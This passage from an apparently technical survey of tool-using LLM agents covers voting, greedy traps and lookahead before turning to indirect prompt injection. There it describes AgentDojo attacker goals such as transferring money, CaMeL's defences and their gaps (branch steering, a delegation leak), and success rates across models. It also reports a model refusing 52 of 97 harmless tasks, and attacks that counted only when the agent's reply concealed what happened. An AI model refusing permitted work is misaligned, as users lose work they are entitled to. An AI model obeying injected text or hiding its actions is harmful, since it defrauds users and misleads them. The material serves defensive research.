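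*Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to tool calls in a simulated online business with 1,000 tools. At each step of a given plan, the model proposes a tool several times and the program runs the most common choice. If the final result is wrong, the program returns to the steps where the votes were most divided, tries another tool and repeats everything that follows. It can do this because the simulator provides a reference answer to show that the run failed, and tools that are safe to run again. A live shop usually has neither.

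Shared errors are the hardest problem because extra votes can't remove them. In a simple model by Anchan and Sen, all the votes on a step copy a single draw with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If each vote is wrong with probability ε < 0.5, the failure rate per step can't fall below ρε, however many votes there are. With ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, that floor is about 0.7%, so a 100-step task would succeed only about half the time. A 50% chance of solving the million-step puzzle would require shared errors to affect fewer than about one step in 1.5 million.

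Many things in tool tasks can cause the same error across votes, such as a misleading tool description or an ambiguous request. If the model overlooks the word "cheaper" in the refund request, most additional votes from the same model will repeat the mistake.

### Greedy choices and traps

Voting also can't fix a step that looks right when the agent takes it but causes trouble later. In the τ-bench exchange task, for example, the agent exchanged one item immediately and then couldn't exchange the other. Voting might well have led to the same early call.

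An agent that chooses one action at a time follows a greedy policy if it always takes the action *a* that it scores highest in its current state *s*, where the score is *û*(*s*, *a*). *VReAct* describes ReAct this way and cites trap rates above 50% and recovery rates near 5%. Those figures come from *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which did not measure them on ReAct agents or tool calls.

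The experiment used questions whose answers lie several links away in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer. They labelled a first move as a trap if it had one of the best immediate scores but led somewhere much worse than another available move, either because the answer was out of reach or because the path was much longer. They then compared four ways of choosing moves:

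| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | **17.8%** | **3.2** | **29.7%** |

Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores. Short lookahead simulates two steps before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates several possible futures, has a model score each one as a whole, and uses those scores to choose the first move. It makes only that move, then plans again. Beam search chose more traps than the greedy method because it considers more paths but still ranks them by immediate scores.

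The researchers selected traps partly by the same immediate score that the greedy method maximizes, so the method was bound to favor them, and the 55.6% doesn't estimate how often agents fall into traps in general. The recovery rate also includes moves after which the agent may no longer have had a path to the answer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. In their example, the action with the higher immediate score leads to nothing, while the only other action leads to a large reward one step later. Looking one step ahead solves this case, but the same problem occurs when the reward is just beyond the lookahead limit.

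The proof covers a score that ignores an action's later consequences, but a ReAct agent may take them into account. It can use its thoughts to consider what an action will make possible or rule out, and training can teach a model to prefer actions that help later. In a separate test on 200 ALFWorld tasks, ReAct with GPT-4o-mini succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent that reasoned before acting and was trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. Lookahead helped ReAct, but training seems able to provide much of the same benefit.

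FLARE also needs a way to simulate what each action would do. A shop agent usually can't simulate a refund or an exchange, but it can use harmless lookups to learn more before it commits to either.

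## Instructions hidden in tool results

Even a read-only lookup can lead an agent to make a harmful call, because a stranger may have written part of the text it returns. A web page, an email or a delivery record can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves text where one of the agent's tools will retrieve it, without ever talking to the agent.

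The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

### Why interleaving is exposed

In a ReAct loop, the policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) chooses each action based on a context that contains every earlier observation. If an attacker wrote part of *o*₂, that text influences *a*₂, stays in the context, and can affect every later action. An agent that can look up a new order number it finds in a delivery record can also be misled by a stranger's note in the same record.

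Decomposition doesn't remove the problem. If the model writes or revises its subproblems after each result, as in Decomposed Prompting, injected text can add a subproblem or reword one. Least-to-most prompting prevents this by fixing the list in advance, but a false answer can still cause errors in later answers that build on it.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* is the standard benchmark for this problem. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting also has attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases in the first version and more in later versions.

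In each case, the attacker's text sits in a tool result that the agent is likely to read. Programs then check the agent's output and the final state of the environment. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because injected text might mislead the judge as well. They report three figures:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted
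- the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

The first two figures matter as much as the third, since an agent that does nothing at all stops every attack.

In one simple defence from the 2024 paper, the model chose the tools it needed before reading any data, and the program withheld the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence works well when the task only requires reading and the attack requires writing. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. The defence also fails when the result of one tool call determines which tool the agent needs next.

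### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restricts the calls themselves as well as the list of tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

1. **A privileged model** reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that makes the calls. It never reads what the tools return.
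2. **A quarantined model** reads untrusted text when the program needs something extracted or summarized. It has no tools.
3. **An interpreter** runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each call, it checks rules about which data may go where. For example, a rule could block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

In ReAct, the model chooses each action based on both the request and the observations. In CaMeL, the model writes a program *p* from the request *u* alone, with probability π(*p* | *u*), and the program then determines each action from the results, *a*ₜ = *p*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ). A result can fill in an argument, like ReWOO's placeholders, or determine which branch runs, but it can't add a line to the program.

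This protects the agent only if the program is specific. In a test from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's text again determined which tools the agent called. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's rules switched off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

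### The refund task under CaMeL

For the refund task, the privileged model might write a program like this:

```python
orders = list_orders()
cheaper = min(orders, key=lambda order: order.price)
record = get_delivery(cheaper.id)
late = ask_quarantined_model("Did this parcel arrive late?", record)
if late:
    refund(cheaper.id)
```

This program includes the condition "only if late", which the ReWOO plan for the same task lacks. Suppose an attacker can edit a free-text note in the record for order B. The note can't make the agent refund order A as well, because the program has only one refund line and takes the order number from the shop's own list.

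The note can still corrupt a value. If it leads the quarantined model to answer "yes", the shop refunds $25 for an order that arrived on time. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and they don't count it as a breach of the plan, because the refund was always one of the program's possible outcomes.

A rule that checks only the argument of `refund` would not help, because the order number is genuine and only the condition is false. Peters-Gill and colleagues also report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies that arise through conditions. It would be better to compare the promised and actual dates in ordinary code, using fields that only the shop's systems can write, so that the note has no effect on the refund.

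### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The most useful comparison comes from *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival design and tests CaMeL against an agent with no defence. It uses AgentDojo and a new benchmark, ReplanInject, in which nearly every task leaves part of the plan to the content the agent reads. In each cell, the first figure is without CaMeL and the second is with it, in percent:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
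|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 82.5 / 42.3 | 56.9 / 46.4 | 34.1 / 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6 / 46.4 | 86.8 / 50.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | about 86 / 7.4 | 20.2 / 9.8 | 68.1 / 0.0 |
| ReplanInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9 / 8.9 | 58.9 / 8.8 | 12.9 / 0.0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of AgentDojo tasks agents completed. With GPT-4.1, attacks also disrupted much of the undefended agent's ordinary work, so the gap in task completion between the agents with and without CaMeL was only about ten points under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the AgentDojo attacks without CaMeL, so adding it only reduced the number of tasks completed.

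Other researchers also found that CaMeL stopped every attack, but they report different task completion rates. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give its reported rate on AgentDojo as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of the released code, which completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured about 30%, using GPT-4o-mini. With the same model, *DRIFT* (2025) had measured 63.6% for a plain ReAct agent. CaMeL's completion rate seems to depend on the model, the rules and how the researchers connected CaMeL to the benchmark.

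CaMeL may lower the success rate less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment, with several agents working together. The success rate fell by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so these results show only the effect of planning in advance.

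The same study found a gap in CaMeL's protection when agents delegate work. Each agent ran CaMeL separately, but a parent agent could put a tool result into the instructions for another agent, which then treated the text as trusted. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and every attack that still succeeded used this gap. Passing results between agents through a separate channel that the second agent's planner could not read reduced the rate to zero.

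### When the next step is in the data

An agent can't turn every request into a complete program in advance. If a user asks it to do whatever a caterer's email requests, it can't know whether that means a payment, a reply or both until something has read the email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to run tests and fix the failures. Each patch can change which tests fail next, so the agent has to plan again after every test run.

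Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way, according to *Trident*, compared with 43 of ReplanInject's 45. This largely explains why CaMeL, with its fixed program, looks so much worse on ReplanInject, but other parts of its design also caused failures. Of CaMeL's 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, 116 completed the task. In 574, the rules blocked a legitimate call because it depended on untrusted data, and in another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. The rules were written for AgentDojo, so rules designed for ReplanInject's tasks might have blocked fewer legitimate calls.

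Planning before seeing any results causes smaller problems too. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing an example, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. In some runs, a tool-using agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead, and the program continued because nobody had anticipated the substitution. A ReAct agent would have had a chance to notice it.

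### Designs between a free loop and a fixed program

A developer doesn't have to choose between full protection and none. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Five of them deal mainly with tool results:

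| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results | Nothing to the choice of action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before it reads any results | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
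| Dual model | One model plans and refers to results only by name, while another reads them without tools | Corrupt the named values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values and steer branches |

The sixth removes the user's own request from the context before the model writes its reply, in case that request contained malicious text.

A fixed plan only partly protects an agent from instructions hidden in tool results. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, and the plan fixes two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

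The action selector may be enough for a shop that handles many similar refunds. One item on the menu could be "refund the cheaper recent order if it was late", and ordinary code would make the comparison. This design gives up most of the agent's flexibility, but routine refunds don't need much.

*Trident* keeps more of that flexibility. Its planner can change the plan after every result, but it receives information about untrusted text only as answers from a fixed set. The program counts each answer against a limit measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among *k* categories uses log₂ *k*. A second limit covers feedback, such as whether a call succeeded. If the limits are β and σ bits, then with the model's random choices and the user's decisions held fixed, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions.

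That bound is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. Even a one-bit answer to "Was the order late?" can do harm if the rules permit a refund. The researchers set the budgets too high to limit any run in the main tests, so the protection came from hiding the raw text, checking each call against rules, and asking the user.

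With this design, GPT-4.1 completed 54.2% of the attacked ReplanInject runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.4%, compared with less than 10% for CaMeL. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. If the user approved everything, up to 4.8% succeeded, depending on the model. The agent asked for approval about once per run. Each run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 for an undefended agent.

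Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that human approval is a weak safeguard if the person is tired or overloaded. It is weakest for a request such as "do what this email says". *Trident* argues that no rule can always separate what the user wants from what an attacker wants in such a case, because the user has let the email determine what the agent should do.

### How well current models resist without such a design

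Developers now train models to resist injected instructions, and AgentDojo's standard attacks rarely work on the best ones. On the multi-agent version, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognized the setting as a security test.

Other tests from 2026 give very different rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers' task was easier than in real life because they could read the whole conversation and knew which harmful call to aim for. But most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid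 what had happened.

*INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6% across the models it tested. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found rates of 58.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 on tests that included tampering with legal filings. A model's score on one benchmark therefore does little to predict its score on another.

Even a single model's vulnerability depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The 200-attempt figures are pass@k for the attacker, who can keep trying and needs only one success.

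Newer models resist these attacks better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% on attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% on instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

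These results weaken the case for running every agent under a fixed program. When a strong model only reads documents and drafts text for a person to check, CaMeL may lose more useful work than it saves. A fixed program is easier to justify for payments and other calls that are hard to reverse, because even a low rate of successful attacks adds up. If an attacker put notes in 5,000 delivery records and 2% of them worked, the shop would pay 100 false refunds.

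The protection can also apply to individual tools. A shop could let the agent look things up in an ordinary ReAct loop and have a program check each refund using only fields that outsiders can't edit. Injected text could still cause unnecessary lookups or distort the agent's reply. If the agent can also send emails, the email tool would need its own check.
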